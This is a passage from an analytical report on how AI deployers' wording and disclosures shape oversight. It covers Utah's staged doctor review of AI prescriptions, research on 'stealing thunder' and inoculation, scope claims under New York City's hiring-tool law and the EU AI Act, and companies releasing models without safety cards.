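| Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10 percent sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | Probably no doctor sees it unless the patient has a problem |

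Accounts of the schedule differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) mentions one doctor in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. In every version, "overseen by doctors" applies to each patient's prescription at first, but only to the programme as a whole by the end. If the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month of the third stage and 20 are wrong, a 10 percent sample will contain about two of them. This helps doctors estimate the error rate over time, but it does not help most of the other 18 patients.

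This may be adequate for acne. The system can choose only from preapproved treatments, and it does not handle severe cases or prescribe pills. Patients can also message a doctor at any time. Having a doctor approve every cream indefinitely would remove much of the saving in cost and waiting time.

The rule for moving between stages is weaker. Nolla must reach 95 percent agreement with doctors, have no serious adverse events and obtain the state's written approval. In the first stage, doctors review prescriptions that the AI has already written, so doctors who approve them without checking carefully would raise the agreement rate and cause review to be reduced sooner. Nolla also says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the AI's recommendations in real cases, but that figure could also reflect passive review unless the clinicians chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.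 Nolla could remove the doubt by having first-stage doctors choose treatments from the face scans and questionnaires alone, then comparing their choices with the AI's.

Other Utah pilots use similar thresholds. Legion Health's AI, which renews existing prescriptions, must reach more than 98 percent agreement with doctors while they check renewals in advance, and more than 99 percent while they check them afterwards, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. Doctronic, which also renews prescriptions, promised "continued physician involvement throughout" after the state's medical licensing board urged officials to shut its pilot down, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*. That phrase would be true even if doctors reviewed very few renewals. Public Citizen, a consumer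 advocacy group, objected in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" under several such designs.

Utah has limited what Nolla can gain from the claim. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids the company to imply that the state endorses its technology. It also bars Nolla's terms of service from excluding liability for harm resulting from the AI's outputs. This partly addresses Green's worry about scapegoats, because Nolla can't use those terms to escape responsibility for a bad prescription.

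A patient in the third stage who reads that doctors oversee the app could still reasonably believe that a doctor had approved her cream. Nolla could prevent this misunderstanding by stating on each prescription whether a doctor has seen it.

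## Raising the objection first

If Nolla stated on each prescription whether a doctor had seen it, the company would be answering a complaint before any patient made it. Deployers can speak before their critics by admitting a weakness while arguing for a system, warning the public about criticism it will soon hear, or announcing a failure before a reporter does. These techniques are easy to confuse, but only announcing a failure necessarily tells outsiders something they did not know.

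### Prolepsis, inoculation and self-disclosure

In rhetoric, prolepsis is stating an objection to one's own argument and answering it immediately. Careful writers do this constantly, and an argument without it is often poor.

The social psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory. In the early 1960s he studied beliefs that people had seldom heard anyone dispute, such as that they should brush their teeth after every meal. A few paragraphs of counterargument were enough to weaken these beliefs. But people resisted the counterarguments better if they had first read weak arguments against the belief, together with replies to them. Reading only arguments in its favour protected them less. McGuire compared the weak arguments to a vaccine, which prepares the body for a stronger infection.

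Self-disclosure, which lawyers and communication researchers call "stealing thunder", means telling one's own bad news before others do. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from an apology, because someone can disclose a fault without explaining it or expressing regret.

The imaginary housing office could use any of these techniques on the objection that its software ranks urgent applications too low.

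| Technique | What the office might write | What it is meant to change |
|---|---|---|
| Prolepsis | "You may worry that urgent cases will get lost. They won't, because staff check the list every day." | Whether readers accept the office's argument now |
| Inoculation | "You will soon hear that a robot hands out housing aid. That is a myth, because staff approve every payment." | How readers respond to critics later |
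| Self-disclosure | "In March our software ranked 14 urgent applications too low, and those families waited three extra weeks." | How readers judge a fault that others might reveal |

In the inoculation example, the office chose a weak version of the criticism. Someone who has learned to dismiss talk of robots may also dismiss a careful report about the ranking. The self-disclosure, by contrast, gives critics a specific month, number and harm to ask about.

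Most evidence on raising an objection first (prolepsis) comes from advertising. *Softening the Blow* (Fennis and Stroebe, 2013) describes a 1987 study by Kamins and Assael that compared one-sided advertisements with ones that admitted a drawback. Admitting the drawback made the message more persuasive, and it worked equally well whether or not the advertiser then refuted it. Readers may therefore find a deployer more persuasive for mentioning an objection, even if the deployer has no good answer to it.

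### Bad news in mock trials

The first experiments on self-disclosure were about lawyers. In *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993) gave 257 college students one of three versions of an assault trial. One version left out a damaging fact about the defendant. In another the prosecutor revealed it, and in the third the defence lawyer revealed it before the prosecutor repeated it. Another 148 students heard a civil negligence trial in which either the opposing lawyer or the plaintiff's main witness revealed a damaging fact about that witness.

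In both trials, the fact did less damage when the side it hurt disclosed it. The researchers' statistical analysis suggested that disclosure made that side more credible, and that this credibility then affected the verdict. Fennis and Stroebe report a similar result from a 1992 study of a politician seeking re-election. Participants who learned of his scandal from him liked him, and were willing to vote for him, almost as much as participants who heard of no scandal.

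Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003), in *Stealing Thunder as a Courtroom Tactic Revisited*, found that lawyers who revealed a damaging fact first didn't need to play it down. Mock jurors reinterpreted the evidence themselves and saw it as less damaging. A company's disclosure could therefore soften readers' judgement without using soothing words like "benign", and an outsider who checks for such words could underestimate the effect.

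### Companies that announce their own failures

In 2005, Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen extended this research to companies. They found that people considered a company more credible when it broke the news of its own crisis than when someone else did.

Fennis and Stroebe then ran three experiments with Dutch students. In the first, 65 students read a news article about an invented drug company whose cholesterol medicine could cause headaches. One version of the article said that the company had revealed this itself, and the other said that an outside agency had. The students could then order a free CD-ROM with a health check made by the same company. Of those who read that the company had come forward, 59 percent ordered it (20 of 34), compared with 13 percent of the others (4 of 31).

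The second experiment, with 71 students, was about a chemical spill in the Rhine and also varied the company's earlier reputation. Students rated the company's trustworthiness from 1 to 5.

| Who revealed the spill | Company with a bad reputation | Company with a good reputation |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 2.83 | 2.77 |
| An environmental group | 2.31 | 2.78 |

Self-disclosure helped only the company with a bad reputation, raising its rating to that of the respected company. In the third experiment, 74 students read about an insurer that had rejected nearly all claims, including justified ones. Disclosing this again helped only the insurer with a bad reputation, though students still trusted it less than the well-regarded insurer. Fennis and Stroebe suggest that people expect a disreputable company to hide things, so a confession surprises them.

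Their finding about reputation is fragile because each combination in the second and third experiments had only about 18 students. It therefore offers little basis for predicting which AI companies would gain most from disclosing their failures.

The content of a confession also affects trust. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues ran six experiments, with scenarios that included a doctor and an anti-corruption politician whose team had accepted a forbidden donation. People found the wrongdoer more trustworthy if he also explained why he was confessing or how he had discovered the problem, even though neither explanation added any substantial fact about the wrongdoing. A company that says it found an incident through its own extensive review, as OpenAI did after the Medicare breach, may earn trust in the same way. OpenAI's explanation is also useful to outsiders, who can ask why the review took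 so long and what else it found.

### Less attention to later criticism

These experiments measured verdicts, trust and the choice of a free CD-ROM rather than scrutiny. *Is old news no news?* (Claeys, Cauberghe and Pandelaere, 2016) came closer by measuring attention. In the first of two studies, participants paid less attention to later negative publicity about an organisation that had disclosed the crisis itself. The publicity they did pay attention to did less harm to the organisation's reputation.

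This affects scrutiny because people don't complain about, investigate or sue over something they have ignored. The researchers drew on commodity theory, which holds that people value information more when it is scarce. The theory implies that readers will value an exposé of a secret more than an article about something the company announced last week. But the later article may contain worse facts. If the housing office discloses that 14 families were delayed and a reporter later finds 400, readers who think they already know the story may never see the larger number.

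The second study makes this more worrying. When the organisation had kept quiet, participants' attention to the bad publicity depended on how much the crisis mattered to them personally, but when it had disclosed the crisis, they paid little attention however much it mattered to them. If the same is true of AI deployments, disclosure could reduce interest even among the people with most reason to complain.

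However, the participants were ordinary readers who could stop reading whenever they liked. Journalists are paid to look for what a company left out, and regulators may have a legal duty to follow up a report. Both may treat a company's admission as a reason to investigate. The study can't show whether they do, so it is much better evidence about public attention than about investigations.

Disclosure could also reduce scrutiny by making people less suspicious. Clementson, Zhao and Beatty (2024), in *Atoning vs. evading when caught transgressing*, asked 905 American voters about politicians facing scandals. Confessing first and apologising both worked better for the politician than stonewalling, changing the subject or staying silent. The first step in the researchers' explanation is whether voters suspect a cover-up. That suspicion is a good reason to investigate, but the experiment measured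 what voters intended to do, not whether they wanted an inquiry.

### Audiences who notice the tactic

Self-disclosure seems to work best on people who don't recognise it as a tactic. In Lee's *Weathering the crisis* (2016), it helped an organisation only when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. In earlier mock trials by Dolnik and colleagues, the tactic failed after the opposing lawyer told jurors that it had been used on them.

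A reporter could act like the opposing lawyer by pointing out that a company published its bad news hours before a critical article was due. This is fair if the timing is documented. Doing it habitually would be harmful, because companies that disclosed faults honestly would get no more credit than those that hid them.

People can also be cynical about a company's confession and still judge the company more favourably for it. Kim and Lee (2021), in *How to maximize the effectiveness of stealing thunder in crisis communication*, collected comments from 286 Korean participants, some of whom regarded corporate self-disclosure as another selfish strategy. Yet in an experiment with 426 Koreans, participants judged companies that disclosed a crisis themselves to be more ethical than companies exposed by others. Disclosure improved a company's credibility more when the company took good follow-up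 action.

Zhou and Shin, in *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?* (2017), concluded that disclosure may also not work equally well in every culture. They analysed six pairs of real crises from Western and non-Western countries, with one crisis in each pair self-disclosed and the other revealed by others. Six pairs are too few to separate the effect of culture from differences between the crises, and Kim and Lee's experiment shows that the tactic can work outside the West.

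Researchers also disagree about whether disclosure makes the problem itself seem less serious. Dolnik and colleagues found that jurors saw evidence as less damaging when it was disclosed, but in Lee's experiment disclosure did not change how severe the crisis seemed. If Lee is right, people may trust a company more for confessing and still think the incident serious enough to investigate.

### Concessions in AI companies' writing

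Leaders of AI companies often raise objections to their own forecasts. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) examines two essays from autumn 2024, *The Intelligence Age* by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei. Barkett finds "qualified acknowledgment" in both, where the writer names a real constraint or risk, explains why people will overcome it, and leaves the optimistic forecast unchanged. For example, Altman concedes that AI will change jobs, but has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do" and observes that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter.

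That passage is ordinary prolepsis, and Barkett accepts that careful writers use it. Barkett judges whether a concession is genuine by asking whether it narrows the claims that follow, introduces a real alternative, or still matters by the end. This test is useful well beyond these essays. For example, a hospital that writes "the tool misses rare conditions, so we don't use it for children" has limited what it will do, while one that writes "no tool is perfect, but ours will transform care" has not.

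Barkett is more critical of Amodei, who begins by saying that he usually avoids talking about AI's benefits because companies that do so can sound like propagandists and some leaders talk like prophets. He then predicts that human lifespans will double and that most mental illness will be cured. Barkett thinks the opening makes Amodei seem reasonable without moderating his forecasts.

This seems too severe. Barkett acknowledges that Amodei seriously tries to analyse five limits on progress, including the need for data and the slow pace of the physical world. Those limits help explain why his main estimate is that AI could speed up biology at least tenfold, rather than a hundredfold. Barkett replies, correctly, that Amodei also entertains far larger numbers, but the limits still affected his main estimate. Two essays about the distant future are also weak evidence of how either company describes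 a product it is releasing.

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) analysed 75 safety-related documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 25 from each. The documents, collected by July 2025, include blog posts, help pages and opinion pieces. They found that the companies spread responsibility for safety widely but leave it unclear who must explain and answer for actual harm.

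| Who | What the companies ask of them or promise |
|---|---|
| The companies | Testing, monitoring, safety committees and published policies |
| Users | Following usage rules, reporting problems and not trusting the output too much |
| Governments | Rules and guidance, which Anthropic wants kept "as surgical as possible" |
| Researchers and civil society | Collaboration, feedback and advice |

Suppose a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice. Everyone listed in the table had a duty beforehand, but the table doesn't show who has to compensate the person. Google's documents address that question mainly by urging governments to be cautious about changing liability law for AI.

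Some of the documents also concede future failures. OpenAI writes that despite its testing "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", and that it cannot predict every way people will abuse its technology. De and colleagues argue that such statements leave companies room to fail. After an incident, a company can say it warned everyone. But the warning is almost certainly true, and a company that claimed to foresee every abuse would deserve less trust. OpenAI says it releases systems gradually because of this limit, so outsiders can apply Barkett's test here too by asking which releases it has delayed or restricted as a result.

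De and colleagues found the documents by searching for words such as "responsibility" and "accountability", so they can't show how prominent these themes are in everything the companies publish. Their interpretations are also difficult to disprove. Google wrote that letting companies set the standards for some contentious uses on their own would be undemocratic, and De and colleagues took this as a way of reinforcing Google's authority over all the ordinary uses. They could have drawn the same conclusion if Google had claimed authority over the contentious uses too.

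Barkett's study and the one by De and colleagues both used critical discourse analysis, a form of close reading that examines how texts support or conceal power. The method can show that a writer raised an objection and moved on without answering it, but Barkett acknowledges that it can't show whether readers noticed, felt reassured or became more suspicious. De and colleagues suggest surveys and experiments to find out. The documents they analysed also predate the incident reports that OpenAI published in 2026, so their study offers little evidence about how AI companies disclose specific failures.

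### When a confession brings more scrutiny

Nearly all the experiments compare a company that reveals its own bad news with one exposed by somebody else. For many AI incidents, the realistic alternative to disclosure is that nobody outside the company ever finds out. A system's logs may be the only record of what it did, and the company owns them. Even a soothing disclosure gives reporters, researchers and regulators something to examine that they would otherwise lack.

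Whether disclosure increases scrutiny overall therefore depends on how many incidents outsiders would have discovered anyway. Suppose each exposed incident leads to ten outside inquiries, and each self-disclosed incident to only four. If a company has 100 incidents and outsiders would find 20 of them, silence leads to 200 inquiries and full disclosure to 400. If outsiders would find 60, silence leads to 600 and disclosure still to 400. More generally, if disclosure reduces the inquiries per incident by a share *r*, it increases the total whenever

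*share of incidents outsiders would find < 1 − r*

In this invented example, *r* is 60 percent, so disclosure increases scrutiny if outsiders would find fewer than 40 percent of the incidents. Nobody has measured either number for AI companies.

The calculation assumes that the company discloses everything. Fennis and Stroebe think a company's decision probably depends most on how confident it is of keeping the incident secret. A company that reasons this way will disclose the incidents outsiders are about to find, because disclosure reduces the damage, and stay silent about the rest, because disclosure would add scrutiny. Outsiders would then get the least new information from the disclosures that help the company most.

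Research on real regulators shows that they can have good reason to scrutinise a firm less after it confesses. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) studied firms that voluntarily reported their own legal violations under a programme sponsored by the US Environmental Protection Agency (Short, 2008). Regulators took the reports as a sign that a firm was policing itself and shifted enforcement towards other firms. The firms that had confessed went on to comply better and improve their environmental performance, so the regulators' trust seems justified.

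In an earlier version of the study, Toffel and Short found strong evidence of these effects only among facilities with clean compliance records, and none among those with worse records. An environmental regulator can look up these records, but a regulator new to AI would have much less history to consult and might relax its scrutiny of the wrong companies.

Admitting a problem can also make things worse for a company. In *A Regime Shift in the SEC Enforcement Cooperation Program*, Leone, Li and Liu studied companies that had to correct overstated earnings. They scored each company's cooperation on four actions: investigating itself, reporting promptly, disclosing prominently and replacing executives. From 2002 to 2010, each extra point went with a 4.2 percent higher chance of enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission and $2.04 million more in penalties. From 2011 to 2014, after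 the commission formalised its cooperation policy in 2010, each extra point went with a 4.6 percent lower chance of enforcement and $2.55 million less in penalties.

The score combines disclosure with other actions, so it doesn't isolate its effect. But prominent disclosure by itself left companies worse off in the earlier period, and prompt reporting appeared to help companies in the later one. After 2010, companies that investigated themselves fared worse only if they kept their findings from the commission.

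Australia's planned AI regulator could create a similar incentive by penalising companies that report cybersecurity incidents late. The penalty would make silence riskier, but only for incidents the regulator could discover without the company's help.

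## Descriptions that decide whether a rule applies

A regulator can penalise a company for reporting an incident late only if the reporting rule applies to that company, and deployers can often influence whether a rule applies to them. A scope claim is a description of a system that places it inside or outside a legal rule or a published commitment. For example, a company might say "this tool only assists our recruiters" when the law covers tools that make decisions. If nobody contests a claim that places the system outside a rule, the deployer doesn't have to carry out the audit, give the notice or file the report that the rule requires. Scope claims can reduce scrutiny without persuading anyone to stop asking questions, as denial and minimisation must, because the public may never learn that the deployer made them.

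Many scope claims are correct. Every rule needs limits, and an employer that sorts applicants by surname in a spreadsheet should not have to pay for a bias audit. Lawmakers also have a good reason to let deployers judge first whether a rule applies, since deployers know how their staff use the software, but this fails when nobody checks that judgement later.

### New York City's definition of a hiring tool

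Researchers have studied this problem most closely in New York City, where enforcement of a law on automated hiring began in July 2023. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers a program if it is derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, if it produces a simplified output such as a score or a recommendation, and if employers use that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" about hiring or promotion.

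An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. For each sex and racial group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool advances 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.75.

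Whether an employer has to do any of this often depends on the words "substantially assist". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined them in a rule, after two earlier drafts and many comments from employers, software companies and advocacy groups. Under the rule, an employer's use of a tool counts if the employer does any of the following:

- relies solely on the tool's output, with no other factors considered
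- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement

This definition is narrower than the ordinary meaning of the phrase. If a tool's score and an interview each count for half of a decision, the tool doesn't outweigh the interview, so it doesn't meet the weighting test. Most applicants would consider half substantial. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier analysis of the public comments, which found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition.

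Official weights can also understate a tool's influence. Suppose an employer scores applicants out of ten, with an interview weighted at 60 percent and a tool at 40 percent. Interviewers give nearly everyone a seven or an eight, while the tool's scores range from two to nine. The interview then separates most applicants by at most 0.6 points (0.6 × 1), but the tool can separate them by up to 2.8 (0.4 × 7). The tool largely determines the ranking, although the employer can truthfully say that the interview has more weight.

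Under the city's guidance, screening counts as an employment decision, so an employer can't avoid the law just by pointing out that people make the final hires. But the law does not apply when an employer uses a tool to search a bank of CVs or choose whom to invite to apply. People the tool passes over at that point never become candidates and have no right to a notice.

### What a missing audit report can mean

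In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues tested how much of this a job seeker could see (*Null Compliance*, 2024). They trained 155 Cornell University students to search the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates. Eighteen of the 391 had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted a notice to applicants.

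No report was found for some 95 percent of these employers, but Wright and colleagues explain that this doesn't show they were breaking the law. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and those that decide it doesn't have nothing to publish. An outsider who finds no report therefore can't tell whether the employer is violating the law or is outside it. The researchers call this "null compliance", a term that describes what the public can know, not a halfway state between obeying the law and breaking it. They list seven possible explanations for a missing report, with very different legal consequences.

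| Possible explanation | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies but is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit and has chosen not to publish it | Yes, if it is using the tool |
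| It notifies applicants by email or post | Not as regards the notice, but it must still post the audit |
| It has posted the documents where few people would find them | Probably, since the rule requires clear and conspicuous posting |

Without the missing information, no one can calculate a compliance rate. Of the 391 employers, 267 were advertising jobs in the city, and the students found audit reports from 14 of those. That could mean that every employer using a covered tool had published an audit or, if 140 employers used one, that only one in ten had.

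Consumer Reports emailed the employers for the researchers to ask whether the students had missed anything. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. This is the best evidence that such claims are common, but most employers never answered, and "does not apply" could mean either that a company used no software of this kind or that it had described its software as a minor aid.

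One employer posted a bias audit beneath a long disclaimer arguing that the rule did not cover its tool. The company may simply have preferred paying for an unnecessary audit to risking a fine. Other employers assured applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools. That alone does not exempt them, because it addresses only one of the rule's three tests. An employer that also considers interviews must still have its tool audited if the tool's score carries the most weight.

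Employers also have a motive to interpret the definition in their own favour, because publishing bad results may be riskier than not publishing them. American regulators often treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but a published figure of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue under other laws. Wright and colleagues calculate that the city's fines could in theory reach $547,500 a year, and note that discrimination cases can cost far more.

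The published audits fit this explanation. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios they contained were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Those clients were hiding a result, and they didn't need to claim that the rule didn't apply to them to do so. But an outsider can't tell their websites from those of employers that honestly believe they are exempt.

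By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98 percent of those companies used software to track applicants. The gap may reflect evasion, but it can't show how much, because a program that merely stores applications needs no audit. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the law led some employers to avoid covered tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing it. Those employers would also have no report to post.

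### The state comptroller's audit

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, examined how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit, published in December 2025, found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department had found one problem when it reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

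These figures count possible violations, not companies, so they don't show that half of the employers broke the law. They are also weak evidence about scope claims. The consultants Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city had taken the 32 companies from lists of employers known to have published audits. Nearly all such employers have accepted that the law applies to them, or at least acted as if it does. The comparison therefore tests how carefully the city read reports that employers had given it. The department overlooked so much in published documents that it seems unlikely to have found tools employers never mentioned, but the auditors' count doesn't test that.

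The audit found that the city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, yet 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to its public hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Better call handling would help only applicants who suspect that a tool was involved. An employer that considers its tool exempt sends no notice, so its applicants have the least reason to call. Claiming an exemption therefore removes both the duty to publish and the notice that might have led someone to challenge the claim.

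The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations fully and one in part, and to make more use of interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. The department may have seen no evidence of widespread violations, but this could be the case even if they were common, because a system that depends on informed complaints produces little evidence when applicants are uninformed.

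Wright and colleagues had attributed part of the problem to the law, which they read as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The comptroller's auditors found that the city was allowed to enforce the law proactively but rarely did. If the auditors are right, the city could check some employers' scope claims without a new law.

None of this shows how many employers avoided an audit by understating a tool's importance. Weak enforcement alone could explain the empty web pages, since an employer that expects no inspection has no need to understate anything. But New York's rules do create the opportunity. Wright and colleagues point out that two employers can use identical software and have different legal duties, because each decides how much influence to give the software. Applicants can't see that decision. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026)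 ordered a study of how these tools affect employees. The study would be more useful if it also counted the tools that employers consider exempt.

### A European exemption that leaves a record

The European Union's AI Act starts from the opposite presumption. It lists sensitive uses of AI, in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, and treats any system intended for one of them as high-risk. These systems must meet requirements for risk management, documentation and human oversight, among others. The provider (the company that develops the system) can claim an exemption if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The law's text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 6*, allows the exemption for four purposes. The hiring examples in the table are invented.

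| Exempt purpose | Possible example in hiring |
|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Copying details from CVs into a standard form |
| Improving the result of work a person has already completed | Correcting the grammar in a recruiter's letter |
| Detecting patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result | Flagging a recruiter who has started to grade much more harshly |
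| A task that prepares for an assessment | Translating foreign certificates before a recruiter reads them |

The exemption makes the framing of a system's task legally relevant, and the last purpose looks especially easy to interpret too broadly. A company could argue that ranking 1,000 applicants merely prepares for the recruiter's assessment. That argument fails if the system profiles people, because the Act then treats any system for a listed use as high-risk. In EU law, profiling includes using personal data to predict how well someone will perform at work. A CV-ranking tool that does this is therefore high-risk in Europe, however modestly its maker describes it. In New York, the same tool might escape an audit because an employer gave it 40 percent of the weight.

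Exempt providers must also write down their assessment before selling the system, register the system in an EU database, and give the assessment to national authorities on request. Regulators can therefore find the companies that have claimed an exemption and ask each one to justify it. Employers in New York make the equivalent decision privately and do not have to record it.

In November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, tried to abolish the registration duty for exempt systems. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026), the European Parliament and the member states' governments rejected this and agreed on a simpler form of registration. Without the register, an authority would have no list of exempt systems and could request an assessment only if it already knew that the system existed. The European Union's *Regulation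 (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". The Commission still had a fair argument, since a company that builds a harmless translation aid gains nothing from registering it. The regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026, also postponed the high-risk rules for listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Europe's approach therefore looks better as written, but it has no enforcement record to compare with New York's.

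In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines that would make the exemption harder to abuse. The law firm Gowling WLG explains in *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* (2026) that a provider could not rely on disclaimers or narrow descriptions if customers would realistically use the system for a high-risk purpose. The provider would also have to describe the system's purpose consistently across all its materials. If a company told regulators that its software "formats applications" but told customers that it "finds your best hires", the inconsistency would be evidence against it.

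The draft addresses two other ways of describing a system as harmless. A provider could not split a ranking system into small modules and call each one procedural, because authorities would assess connected systems as a whole. Freshfields, another law firm, notes that a component could avoid the high-risk category only if it were genuinely separable and did not contribute to the high-risk purpose. Nor could a provider avoid the category by having a person make the final decision. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* explains that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change what the system is for. The Act makes human oversight a duty for high-risk systems, so a provider can't also offer it as a reason for exemption.

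These guidelines are not binding. The final version was due by the end of 2026, according to *Issue 6 draft high risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. Even a strict final version would leave the first judgement to the provider, and a brief database entry may lack the detail to reveal a mistake.

The register also has a gap, because it includes exempt systems only if their makers accept that the systems are AI and that their use is on the sensitive list. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) confirms that some automated decision-making systems fall outside the Act because they do not meet its definition of AI. A company that describes its product as a set of fixed rules may therefore have nothing to register. A regulator that finds no entry for that product faces the same uncertainty as the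 students in New York, who could not tell an exempt employer from one that had ignored the law.

### When a score counts as a decision

A similar problem had already arisen under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on people. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. When someone who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had scored her, the agency gave only general information. It argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

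The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in December 2023. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The court worried that counting only the lender's refusal would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA could say that it decided nothing, while the lender might be unable to explain a score it had not calculated. The German court that referred the case had observed that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

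The test in the SCHUFA ruling depends on how lenders use the score, whatever SCHUFA calls it, so outsiders with access to the files can check it. Suppose a bank refuses 96 of every 100 applicants with low scores and 8 of every 100 with high ones. That pattern suggests strong reliance, but the bank would need a blind test to show whether its loan officers would have refused the same people without seeing the score. The ruling sets no percentage, so a bank that refuses 60 of every 100 low-scoring applicants could dispute that it relies "strongly" on the score.

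The US government faces the same difficulty with its own systems. Under an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, federal agencies must take extra precautions with "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A system can qualify even when a person oversees the decision, so human oversight, the most familiar argument for exemption, is not enough by itself to exempt a system. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact.

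But "principal basis" allows an argument like the one New York's employers can make. If a benefits officer considers a fraud score together with an interview and bank records, the agency could describe the score as one factor among three. Whether that is accurate depends on how often the interview and the records change the result. Agencies initially classify their own uses of AI, and outsiders learn about the classifications largely from the agencies' own inventories. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) discusses how New York City also relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools.

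### "Experimental" and "not a frontier model"

AI companies also make scope claims about their own promises. The leading developers have said they will publish safety information about their most capable models, usually in a model card or system card. Outside researchers use these documents to see which dangers a company tested for and what it found. Whether the promise applies depends on which models and releases count, and the company chooses how to describe both.

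In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public without a model card. The company explained that the release was "experimental", and said it had already tested the model for safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a short model card about three weeks after the launch.

Google's explanation has some merit, because companies often revise experimental models and a report on an early version can soon be out of date. But the label describes how finished the product is, while a safety report is meant to inform people about the risks of using it. The public had access throughout the experimental period, so anyone who wanted to misuse the model could have done so then. The label would have been a much better reason to wait if Google had limited access to a few hundred testers under contract.

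In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card. The company said it would not publish a separate one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", meaning not among the most advanced. The distinction is reasonable if the company has already tested and reported on a stronger model, since a weaker one may add little danger. But a model can be weaker overall and still be stronger at particular tasks. OpenAI was promoting GPT-4.1 partly for its improved coding, an ability that also matters for cyberattacks. To support its claim that GPT-4.1 didn't need its own system card, the company would have needed to show that its earlier tests covered coding ability at least as strong as GPT-4.1's.

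Both companies were interpreting voluntary commitments, so critics could complain but had no regulator to ask for a ruling. A company could make its commitment harder to reinterpret by tying it to facts that outsiders can check, such as the date the public gains access. Google could have answered much of the criticism by publishing its existing results on launch day, marked as provisional.

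## Effects on news coverage

When a company interprets its own voluntary promises, reporters are among the few outsiders who can dispute its account. They may repeat the company's wording, or it may persuade them that there is nothing to investigate. A reporter can repeat wording without being persuaded by it, for example by quoting a court's assurance that judges make every decision and then disputing it in the rest of the article. Researchers have good evidence that news stories follow the wording of press releases, but hardly any on whether reassuring wording leads to fewer critical stories.

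### A trial that edited press releases

The strongest evidence that wording passes into the news comes from health research. For *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), Adams, Challenger and colleagues worked with nine UK press offices at journals, universities and research funders. The offices sent them 312 press releases just before publication, and the researchers randomly assigned each release to one of four groups.

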